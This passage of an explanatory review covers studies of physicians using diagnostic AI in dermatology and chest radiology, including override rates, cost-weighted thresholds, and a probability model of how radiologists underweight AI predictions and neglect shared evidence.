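The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, and the experts, with more than ten years of experience, changed 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues used speed to estimate confidence, counting an answer as confident if it came faster than the reader's own average. When experts disagreed with the AI, they switched 53.9% of the time if they had been slow and 29.8% if they had been quick. AI support raised their accuracy by 13.4 points on the slow answers but did not improve it on the quick ones.

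Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. That may be good advice, but it is based on 15 experts and a rough measure of confidence. The least experienced readers tended to accept the AI's diagnosis even when they had answered quickly.

In a follow-up with 155 readers, the researchers altered some of the AI's answers by moving the highest probability from the correct diagnosis to a random wrong one. The typical reader gained 9.5 points from the unaltered answers and lost 6.3 points from the altered ones, and experts were misled too. Real AI errors could mislead readers even more, because they are more likely than a random wrong diagnosis to resemble the correct one and so should be harder to reject. An expert who never overrode the AI would accept all such errors.

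Eleven physicians in Vienna reassessed lesions they had examined before surgeons removed them. They saw photographs, basic facts about the patient and the AI's probabilities, but did not know that the patients had been theirs. Their share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. In 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions, they switched from removal to monitoring, with no matching increase in wrong switches on malignant ones.

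The AI had its largest advantage on actinic keratoses, where its help raised readers' accuracy by 31.5 points. Tschandl and colleagues found that the network gave unusual weight to the skin around these lesions, which is always sun-damaged. When they told 189 medical students to look for this damage, the students' accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% without AI help. Clinicians can check a clue like this themselves, but if they are given only a probability, they can only decide whether to trust it.

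### Advice that reflects the cost of each error

Readers who saw only the probability of malignancy switched their answer between benign and malignant at an average probability below 25%, without being told to. This follows the rule on unequal harms, which sets a lower threshold when a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy. An AI that just names the most likely diagnosis does not account for those harms.

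Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, trained an AI to account for the harm of different misdiagnoses. They began with an ordinary network that gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses. They then trained a smaller network on top of it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, in this case naming a diagnosis, and learns from the rewards. Dermatologists set a reward or penalty for every pairing of named and true diagnosis, and the smaller network learned to predict the reward for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest.

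Suppose the ordinary network gives a lesion a 70% chance of being a mole and a 30% chance of being melanoma, and the penalty is again ten points for a missed melanoma and one for a false alarm. The average penalty is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for answering "mole" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points for answering "melanoma". The ordinary network would classify the lesion as a mole, and the cost-weighted one should classify it as melanoma.

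The cost-weighted network made more errors than the ordinary one on the 1,511 test images (333 versus 298), but it recognised more of the 171 melanomas (about 136 versus about 105). Barata and colleagues then had 89 dermatologists diagnose images both unaided and with the probabilities produced by one of the two networks.

| | Unaided | Aided by ordinary AI | Aided by cost-weighted AI | Ordinary AI alone | Cost-weighted AI alone |
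|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Best management chosen | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% | | |

The figures for AI alone come from the whole test set and are averaged across the seven diagnoses, so a difference of a point or two from the aided figures means little. Unaided dermatologists and the ordinary AI each recognised just over 60% of melanomas, while dermatologists using that AI recognised 69%, so some of their overrides must have correctly identified melanomas that the AI had called something else.

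The cost-weighted network's predictions were also less certain. Their median entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.30 to 1.46 bits, on a scale from 0, when all the probability is on one diagnosis, to about 2.8, when all seven are equally likely. Barata and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists may have improved because the network was less overconfident, but the change in costs could equally explain the improvement, since the experiment altered both at once. A dermatologist who doesn't know that the AI has already lowered its threshold for melanoma may also lower their own out of caution, and so count the harms twice.

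A simpler method, lowering the probability at which the ordinary network recommends treatment, may make reinforcement learning unnecessary. When the only choices were to remove or dismiss a lesion, both methods caught about 88% of malignant and precancerous lesions, compared with 78% for the unadjusted network. When local treatment was a third choice, 5.2% of these lesions were mismanaged with lowered thresholds, compared with 13.4% with reinforcement learning.

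In a simulation of high-risk patients with many moles, the reinforcement learning model recommended removing 34 of 55 early melanomas and monitoring 11 more, while the standard thresholds led to the removal of 14. It achieved this partly by recommending monitoring for 3,045 harmless lesions, which would mean many return visits. Barata and colleagues did not give the dermatologists advice from the threshold version, so the gains in the table support weighting errors by how harmful they are, but don't show which method of weighting is better.

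### A suggestion on the list but not at the top

Most of the images in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) showed rashes and other inflammatory-looking diseases rather than suspected tumours. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians, who typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph without a menu of options. If the AI's single suggestion was not among them, they could put it at the top of their list, add it lower down or ignore it. Biopsy is not the usual test for most of these diseases, so the reference standard was the label from a textbook or other source, which three dermatologists had reviewed.

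Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got a real AI that was right on 47% of all the images. The other half got the same AI with about two-thirds of its errors secretly corrected, raising its accuracy to 84%. On the eight diseases that made up most of the set, the real AI raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. The real AI alone was right on about 57% of these images. With the improved AI, primary-care physicians reached about 31%, four points above unaided dermatologists.

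Groh and colleagues decline to compare the AI with the physicians directly, because the AI chose among nine labels and the physicians had hundreds of possible answers. That is a fair reason not to compare their skill, but a physician who made every AI suggestion the leading diagnosis would have matched the AI's 57% accuracy. So for every 57 correct suggestions, dermatologists ended with a different leading diagnosis at least 21 times and primary-care physicians at least 35 times. Their caution was understandable, because they could not have known that the AI's short list of labels fitted the images so well.

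Physicians did list many of the correct suggestions among their possible diagnoses. The share of images with at least one correct diagnosis listed rose from 37% to 60% for dermatologists and from 17% to 47% for primary-care physicians. Whether a suggestion listed second counts as overridden depends on what happens next. It could still prompt a biopsy or a referral, but it won't determine the first treatment.

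Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with an incorrect suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They learned the correct answer after each image, which seems to have affected their trust in the AI. On the 236 images where both versions of the AI gave the same suggestion, dermatologists updated their lists of diagnoses 47% of the time with the improved version and 40% with the real one.

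The order of the buttons also affected accuracy. Half of the physicians saw the button for keeping their list first and the one for putting the suggestion at the top last. With the AI, dermatologists in this group were 12 points less accurate than those who saw the reverse order, and primary-care physicians were 7 points less accurate. The difference for dermatologists was larger than the 9 points they gained from the real AI, so some of the overrides in experiments like this one must be due to the layout of the screen.

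All groups of physicians were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, by about four percentage points overall. The real AI was about equally accurate on both, at 58% and 56% on the main diseases, but its help widened the gap for primary-care physicians by five points. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, which would make them worse at judging which of the AI's suggestions to accept.

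### Patients in the clinic

A photograph leaves out the patient's history and how the lesion feels. For *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler and colleagues, 2023), 22 dermatologists examined patients in person and recorded how likely each suspicious mole-like lesion was to be malignant. They then saw the score from Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial AI, and could revise their decisions. Of the 228 lesions, 38 were melanomas. Pathologists examined 125, and the rest were diagnosed through follow-up and expert agreement. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), a review, reports these counts.

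| | Unaided | Aided | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised, of 38 | 32 | 38 | 31 |
| Moles correctly called benign, of 190 | 137 | 159 | 169 |
| All correct, of 228 | 169 (74.1%) | 197 (86.4%) | 200 (87.7%) |

The aided dermatologists were slightly less accurate overall than the AI, but few patients would choose the AI on these figures. The dermatologists overrode it on all seven melanomas it had missed and accepted its reading of the other 31. They also rejected between 10 and 31 of its 169 correct benign readings. On balance, the overrides found seven more melanomas and added ten false alarms, which is an improvement for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

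The review's abstract gives the aided dermatologists' sensitivity as 91.9%, but that is the average of their sensitivity and specificity. Their measured sensitivity was 100%, though with only 38 melanomas, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 91%.

With the AI's help, the dermatologists called 31 moles malignant but chose to remove 84, down from 104 before they saw its scores. They were evidently removing moles they thought were probably harmless, as a precaution.

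Every dermatologist in that study saw the AI's score, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the lesion twice. An earlier Korean study, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (Kim, 2022), used a control group to check for this effect. Trainee doctors with AI help went from 46.5% to 58.3% correct on 144 patients, while trainees who only reviewed their photographs went from 46.1% to 51.8% on another 141. The difference between the two groups' final scores could have been due to chance. The AI alone got 53.5% right, less than the trainees it had helped. Those trainees changed 41 of their leading diagnoses after seeing its suggestions, gaining 29 correct diagnoses and losing 12.

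A randomised trial followed at a hospital in Seoul, in 576 patients with lesions suspected of being skin cancer. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han et al., 2022) reports that 53.9% of diagnoses were correct with AI help and 43.8% without it. Kim gives slightly different figures for the same trial and adds the trainees' answers before they saw the AI's diagnoses, as well as the AI's score on its own.

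| | Unaided group | AI group, first answer | AI group, after AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 29.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% | |
| Dermatology residents | 56.6% | 50.3% | 51.7% | |
| All | 43.4% | 40.0% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

Only the interns, who had the least training in dermatology, benefited; the residents' results barely changed. Overall, the trainees with AI help outperformed the AI alone. Judging by the totals, their overrides corrected about ten more diagnoses than they made wrong.

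The trainees' advantage makes sense because the AI had not been trained on 30 of the 83 conditions that turned up, and the trainees could question the patients and touch the lesions. The hospital's attending dermatologists, who did not use the AI, correctly diagnosed 59.3% of the same patients and would have done worse by deferring to it. Han and colleagues also found that, with the AI's help, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2% in cases where its first three suggestions were all wrong.

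Trainees' leading diagnoses did not improve over the first ten cases but later improved by as much as 22 points. Experiments in which each reader sees only ten or twenty images may therefore understate what people can learn to do with an AI.

### Newer models and decisions without a second reader

Newer systems build on foundation models, large networks that learn from many kinds of images before developers adapt them to particular tasks. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes one such model, PanDerm. The paper's reader study took its images from the same 1,511 that Tschandl and Barata used, so agreement among the three experiments is weaker evidence than if each had used different patients.

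The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a larger comparison by Anriot and colleagues. It used 1,117 other cases, including rare and atypical ones, and 652 physicians took part between 2023 and 2025. McNulty (2026) reports that physicians with more than ten years of experience chose the right diagnosis 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm and 56.7% for an older network.

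The AI did better at separating benign from malignant lesions. It correctly identified 94 to 97% of the benign ones, and the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 0.82, which implies that it caught only about 70% of the malignant ones. The physicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. A dermatologist using such an AI would have good reason to override many of its benign readings, unless someone first lowered its threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

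Performance also varies widely between systems. In the prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, the sensitivity of AI alone for melanoma ranged from 16% to 100%. The algorithm with the lowest sensitivity missed 46 of 55 melanomas.

UK services first used the DERM system with a dermatologist rereading its cases, and have since begun to let it decide some cases alone. The review includes results for two versions at two clinics. The earlier version missed 8 of 173 melanomas and correctly gave a negative result for 3,070 other lesions. A dermatologist rereading all of its negatives would have seen one melanoma in about every 385 lesions. If that dermatologist caught every melanoma but also sent back 5% of the harmless lesions, there would be about 19 unnecessary appointments for each melanoma found. Many people would consider that worthwhile, but it is hard to stay attentive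 to such a task all day.

The later version missed none of 76 melanomas and gave a negative result for 2,547 of 3,151 other lesions, so a second read of the negatives would have found no melanomas. But the number of melanomas is small, and an AI that misses 4% of them would still catch all 76 about one time in twenty. The counts also omit other skin cancers, which a service must rule out before it discharges anyone. A second read would also give early warning if the AI performed worse at a new clinic. A service that stops rereading every negative could keep some of that protection by having a dermatologist check a random sample.

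## The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

In most of the skin experiments, clinicians judged a photograph with little information about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such information helps radiologists, and whether an AI's predictions help them as much. They released the study as a working paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford University's healthcare system under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. This two-by-two design let the researchers measure the effect of each kind of information and check whether having one made the other more useful. The clinical history consisted of the treating physician's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes described the symptoms in detail, while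 others contained only the word "trauma".

The predictions were probabilities from an algorithm that used only the image. Researchers had trained it in 2019 on the CheXpert X-rays. The radiologists gave their own probabilities by moving a slider, and stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They could therefore override the AI to different degrees. If the AI gives 60%, a radiologist who reports 10% departs further from it than one who reports 40%.

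### Three ways of assigning the cases

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have taken a very large number of them, and they are expensive to hire. Each radiologist therefore worked both with and without the AI. However, a radiologist who has already seen the AI's prediction for a patient may remember it when later working without it. Agarwal and colleagues used three arrangements with different weaknesses.

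| Arrangement | Radiologists | Cases for each radiologist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient once | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition | Nobody reads the same patient with and without AI |
| Each patient four times | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier predictions |
| Each patient twice | 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | A second look might help even without AI |

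The two-week gaps, called washout periods, seem to have worked. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The average results were also similar in all three arrangements.

The 33 radiologists who read each patient's case four times worked at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. The others came from teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for American hospitals. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before. Before starting, all participants read about the algorithm and its published performance, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

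Some of the teleradiologists, chosen at random, could also win $120. Their chance of winning rose as their average squared error fell, so their best strategy was to report the probability they actually believed. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### No average gain from the AI

The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, where the heart or the structures around it look abnormal. The reference standard was the panel of five chest specialists described earlier. If a radiologist reports a 30% chance of a finding, the error is 70 points if the panel considers the finding present and 30 points if the panel considers it absent.

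The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists working without it. An ideal combination of the radiologists' unaided reports and the AI's predictions would have reached 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists could therefore have gained from the AI, and they also had information that it lacked.

With only the X-ray, the radiologists' reports were on average 21 points away from the AI's predictions and 23 points away from the panel's answers. Seeing the predictions moved their reports 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions but no closer to the panel's answers. The average error rose by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Clinical history cut the error by 4.0%, or about 0.9 points. The AI was no more useful to radiologists who also had the history, and it made them about 4% slower.

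Too small a sample is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. According to Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024), a pilot with five radiologists had suggested that AI would improve accuracy on airspace opacity by 1.5 points. The team calculated that it needed at least 4,000 readings to detect an effect of that size, and it collected about 21,000. The margin of error on the final estimate ranges from an improvement of about half a point to a decline of about one point.

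General distrust of the AI doesn't explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

The radiologists' recommendations on treatment or follow-up agreed with the panel 73.2% of the time, but not every disagreement was a mistake. The radiologists recommended action on 31% of the possible findings, about twice as many as the panel considered present. From these choices, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as harmful as a miss. By the rule on unequal harms, such a radiologist should act on any finding that has more than about a one in three chance of being present.

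### Gains and losses that cancelled out

Gains and losses of similar size offset each other in the average. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality below 20%, radiologists who saw its prediction lowered their own probabilities and became more accurate. When the prediction was in the uncertain middle range, they became less accurate, both in the probabilities they gave and in their decisions about follow-up.

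Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is confident in 60 of 100 readings and its help lowers the error by 2 points in each. If its help raises the error by 3 points in each of the other 40, the gains and losses each total 120 points, and the average error stays the same.

The harm in the middle range occurred because radiologists adjusted their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have meant lowering them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes: radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as independent of their own.

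The AI's predictions were also generally high. They averaged about 31% for the 159 radiologists who read each patient once, whereas the panel found each of the two abnormalities in only 13 to 17% of patients. A prediction of 40% was therefore probably weaker evidence of disease than it looked. The high predictions don't lower the AI's AUC, which depends only on how the AI ranks the patients.

The AI's effect also depended on how sure the radiologists had been without it. It helped them when they had been uncertain and made their readings worse when they had been confident that the abnormality was absent. Tschandl and colleagues had found something similar in dermatology, where experts benefited from AI only on the diagnoses they had made slowly.

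When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it had a smaller error on its own than radiologists who saw its prediction, so departing from its reading made them less accurate on average. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI alone, and they did best without seeing its prediction. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to show how radiologists and the AI compare when the AI is confident that an abnormality is present.

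### How much depends on the panel

The panel consisted of five specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. No definitive test could confirm their answers, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other reference standards. One was the average opinion of the other participants, which agreed with the panel in about 89% of cases.

The AI's lead over the radiologists disappeared when the participants' average replaced the specialists' judgement as the standard. The AI was then better than only 43% of the participants if those setting the standard had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had seen only the X-ray. This standard probably favours the participants, who may share habits that the specialists don't have. The specialists should be the better judges, but nobody can show that they were right about each patient, so the claim that this AI beats most radiologists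 is less secure than the figure of 78% suggests.

The effect of showing radiologists the AI's predictions depends less on the choice of standard. It ranged from a small improvement of 0.6 points, when the researchers used the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no, to a deterioration of 1.9 points, when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. When the researchers kept only the 73% of cases on which the panel was clearly on one side, the error rose by 0.7 points.

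The benefit of clinical history depends more on who sets the standard for a correct reading. The panel had read the same histories, so participants who read them had a better chance of agreeing with it. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. That standard is poor for judging the value of a history, but the comparison suggests that the 4.0% improvement partly reflects access to the same information as the panel.

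Participants might also have taken less care than they would with real patients, since they knew the cases were old. However, they disagreed with the panel in roughly 19% of cases, about as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the X-rays for treatment.

### An algorithm from 2019

The algorithm is old and worked from images reduced to 320 by 320 pixels. Many commercial products mark where the suspected abnormality is on the X-ray, but this algorithm gave only probabilities. Developers now have more data. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, for example, describes a system trained on about 384,000 images from two public collections and then on another 11,156 from its developers' own retrospective data.

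A better algorithm would probably have helped the radiologists more. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the participants and all 15 findings for which they had seen AI predictions. AI assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average probability. It raised their error by 1.5 points when the prediction was 20 to 40 points off, and by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off, though such large AI errors were rare.

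Radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points when the AI's prediction was 20 to 40 points too high and fell by 2.7 points when it was too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn against treating these figures as causal, because the X-rays an AI misreads also differ from other X-rays in ways that affect radiologists.

A newer AI that made fewer large errors could well help radiologists on average, but they could still do worse than the AI alone. By the break-even rule, a more accurate AI gives radiologists fewer opportunities for useful overrides, so those who kept discounting its predictions as much as before would lose more accuracy. The experiment can't show whether they would adjust to a better tool.

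### A small gain in yes-or-no answers

Agarwal and colleagues registered several groups of findings before the experiment, one of which consisted of the two findings in the main analysis. They also pooled 13 specific and general findings that had AI predictions, and the AI still made no difference to the average error. On the overall question of whether the X-ray was abnormal, the AI may have raised the error by 1.3 points, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

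Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data from all 227 radiologists and found a small gain from AI. Martin added the overall judgement of abnormality and the presence of medical devices to the 13 findings, making 15, and converted every probability to a yes or no using a 50% cutoff. The radiologists' answers agreed with the panel's 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. That gain of 0.52 percentage points is about one more correct answer for every 13 patients.

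The scoring method is a more likely reason for the difference than the extra findings, which are unlikely to explain it because pooling 13 of the 15 had not produced a gain in the original analysis. Suppose two patients have no abnormality, and the AI's prediction moves one radiologist's estimate of the probability of an abnormality from 55% to 45% and another's from 5% to 20%. In Martin's count, one wrong answer becomes right and nothing else changes. Measured in probabilities, one error falls by 10 points and the other rises by 15, so the average error increases.

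Both ways of scoring are reasonable. Probabilities matter if the treating physician acts on how sure the radiologist is, and yes-or-no answers matter if the physician only wants to know whether a finding is there.

As in screening, however, a reader can score well by never reporting a finding. The panel judged only about 6% of the 15 possible findings present, so answering "absent" every time would score higher than the radiologists did, whether or not they had AI. A gain of half a point could in principle come from radiologists becoming more reluctant to report findings.

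That is probably not the whole explanation. In Yu and colleagues' study of 140 radiologists, AI help raised each radiologist's sensitivity by 2 to 12 points, while specificity rose for some and fell for others. If 6% of findings are present, a 6-point rise in sensitivity would by itself add almost 0.4 points to the share of correct answers.

The radiologists' ranking of cases may have improved too. Yu and colleagues sorted the radiologists into five bands by unaided AUC. With AI, the AUC across all findings rose by 0.02 to 0.07 in the top three bands, and the estimates for the other two were too imprecise to show whether it changed. A radiologist can rank patients better while giving probabilities that are, on average, as far from the panel's answers as before.

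The result that AI did not help is therefore firm for the probabilities radiologists gave on the two main findings, but it does not hold for every measure of their performance. Some of the gain in yes-or-no answers may come from rereading, because the 35 radiologists who read each patient twice always had the AI's help on the second reading.

### Why experience did not predict who benefits

About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with AI on the two main findings. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the AI only to them. The skin experiments suggested that the radiologists who benefit would be the least experienced.

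Yu and colleagues tested this with a survey that 136 of their 140 radiologists completed. The radiologists had between 1 and 45 years of experience, 35 of them specialised in chest radiology, and 73 had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics, alone or in combination, reliably predicted how much the AI helped.

The half of the radiologists who benefited most cut their error by 0.47 points across all findings, and the error of the other half rose by 0.36 points. When the researchers instead used the three characteristics to predict who would benefit more, the two resulting groups each improved by less than 0.1 points. The margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still have a moderate effect that this analysis missed.

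The results may differ from those in dermatology partly because skill varied less among the participants. The interns who gained so much in the Seoul trial had hardly any dermatology training, whereas everyone in this experiment was a professional radiologist. Years of experience may also be a poor measure of skill at reading these particular X-rays.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested directly whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI gained more from it. A simple comparison, which suggests that they did, is misleading because the gain is the unaided error minus the aided error. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases will have both a higher unaided error and a larger apparent gain. The weakest radiologists would therefore seem to gain the most even if the AI helped nobody.

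To avoid this, the researchers measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another. In the simple comparison, each additional point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points more gain. With separate patients, the remaining association was small enough to be due to chance. Earlier studies that reported larger gains for weaker readers may have had the same problem if they used the same cases for both measurements.

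Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it. Martin, who also kept the patients separate, found that less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but this pattern was clear only after accounting for how well each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy.

Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure each radiologist's performance with and without the AI on a representative set of patients before deciding who should use it. That would take many more cases than a short trial provides, because most findings are rare and the typical gain or loss is less than a point. Results from a few dozen X-rays would mostly reflect chance.

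## Why a more accurate AI helped so little: underweighting, shared errors and overconfidence

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw predictions from an AI that outperformed most of them. They moved towards those predictions, but on average they came no closer to the panel's answers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how the radiologists combined the AI's reading with their own. Judging whether they combined the two badly requires a standard for combining them well, which a little probability theory provides.

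### Odds and the weight of evidence

The odds of a finding are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and a 50% chance means odds of 1.

Odds are convenient because new evidence multiplies them by a single number, the likelihood ratio. This is how often such evidence appears in patients who have the finding, divided by how often it appears in patients who don't. If an AI gives a certain score to 40% of patients with the finding and 5% of those without it, that score has a likelihood ratio of 8. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the finding, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

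Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly adds the logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio to their own log-odds. Agarwal and colleagues let radiologists depart from this rule by giving each part a weight, as the economist David Grether did in 1980 to study how people revise their beliefs:

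final log-odds = *b* × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

This is the correct rule when both weights are 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and automation bias when *b* is larger.

In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (*b* = 0.26) and their own opinions nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88).

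If a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and an AI prediction based on independent evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8, the correct odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, the likelihood ratio shrinks to 8^0.26, or about 1.7, and the radiologist's own odds become 0.25^0.88, or about 0.30. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.5, a 34% chance. Asked for a yes or no, this radiologist says no and overrides the AI, although all the evidence together makes the finding twice as likely to be present as absent. The decision on follow-up would be closer, since the typical radiologist in the experiment followed up when the chance was above about one in three.

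### Evidence that both readings share

The example assumed that the two readings were independent, which is rarely true of two readings of one image. A shadow that makes the radiologist suspicious will often raise the AI's score too. Among patients who, according to the panel, did not have a finding, radiologists who had not seen the AI's predictions still gave higher probabilities to those with higher predictions. Agarwal and colleagues call it signal dependence neglect to treat the AI's reading as independent evidence despite this overlap.

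Overlap with what the radiologist has already seen usually makes the AI's reading less informative than it appears. Suppose the prediction with a likelihood ratio of 8 rests largely on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, and so should only double the odds. The correct odds are then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or a 33% chance, which is almost exactly what the radiologist in the example reports. Heavily discounting a second reading of the same image can therefore be a sensible rule of thumb, and the estimate of 0.26 probably makes the radiologists look more dismissive of the AI than they were.

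But one discount can't suit every patient, and sometimes the overlap reverses what a prediction means. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow, take it for an old scar, and put the chance of disease at 10%, while the AI gives a middling score. The table uses invented figures to show how often the AI might give such a score.

| | Middling score if disease is present | Middling score if disease is absent | Likelihood ratio |
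|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Patients with a scar-like shadow | 35% | 50% | 0.7 |

Among all patients, a middling score is weak evidence of disease because most healthy lungs score very low. But scars often push healthy patients into the middle range, and patients with both a scar-like shadow and disease tend to score higher still, so for this patient a middling score is weak evidence against disease. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.11 by 0.7 gives correct odds of about 0.08, or a 7% chance. A radiologist who treats the score as independent evidence multiplies by 1.5 instead and reports 14%. Using the score has made this radiologist's estimate less accurate, although nothing is wrong with the score itself.

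Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this kind of reversal is common. In 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction pointed one way on its own and the other way once they accounted for what the radiologist had already concluded.

### Which mistakes can make help harmful

Underweighting by itself does no harm. If someone gives their own opinion full weight, gives the AI's evidence too little, and allows correctly for any overlap, the AI always moves them in the right direction, but not far enough. In the first example, they would move from 20% to 30% when they should move to 67%. If the smaller move takes them past the threshold for acting, the full move would too. So whenever the AI changes their decision, it changes it to the one that the evidence as a whole supports.

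Such a reader loses some of the benefit, because some decisions that should change don't, but on average does at least as well with the AI as without it. The reader can still do worse than the AI alone. A mediocre reader who gives an excellent AI a quarter of its proper weight will improve a little but remain much less accurate than the AI, much like the physicians in Hwang and colleagues' test and in the South African tuberculosis experiment.

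Overweighting, by contrast, can turn a justified no into a yes. If the radiologist starts at 20% and the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct probability is 43%. A radiologist who counts the evidence twice multiplies the odds by 9 and arrives at 69%. Ignoring the overlap can also do harm, as the scar example shows. This can happen however little weight the AI gets, because the radiologist's estimate moves in the wrong direction.

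The reassuring result about underweighting holds only if *d* is exactly 1. If *d* is below 1, the radiologist's own opinion drifts towards 50% whenever an AI prediction is on the screen, even one that carries no information. At a *d* of 0.88, a radiologist who would have said 32% says 34%, which is enough to cross a one-in-three threshold without any new information. In the scar example, giving the misread score a weight of 0.26 would alone raise the radiologist's answer only from 10% to 11%, and the drift raises it further, to about 14%. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the findings with AI predictions, *d* was 1.07, so the drift may be specific to the two findings in their main analysis.

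### Testing the explanations against the readings

Estimating the weights requires the same radiologist's reading of the same patient with and without the AI. The 68 radiologists who read patients more than once supplied 11,420 such pairs. Agarwal and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on the panel's answers to estimate how likely each finding was, given the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They used this estimate as the correct combination of the two and compared it with what the radiologists reported.

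They fitted three versions of the model, which differ in how much overlap they suppose the radiologists allowed for.

| What the radiologist is supposed to do | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the AI's reading as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allow for their own reading of the finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allow for both readings of all the findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

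The misfit score rises when a version's errors show patterns that shouldn't be there if the version were right. The independent version fits far better than the other two, and statistical tests reject both of the others in its favour.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by what would happen if a radiologist took the AI's evidence at face value. For each group, they compared the AI's actual effect on the error with the effect each account predicts. Effects are in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements.

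| The AI's evidence at face value | Share of readings | Observed | Underweighting and ignoring overlap | Underweighting only | Correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 | −8.5 |

Underweighting alone predicts improvements in all three rows, but the radiologists got worse in the last two. Only the account with both mistakes predicts those declines. But it predicts the size of the effects poorly, and in the first row its prediction is further from the observed improvement than the prediction from underweighting alone.

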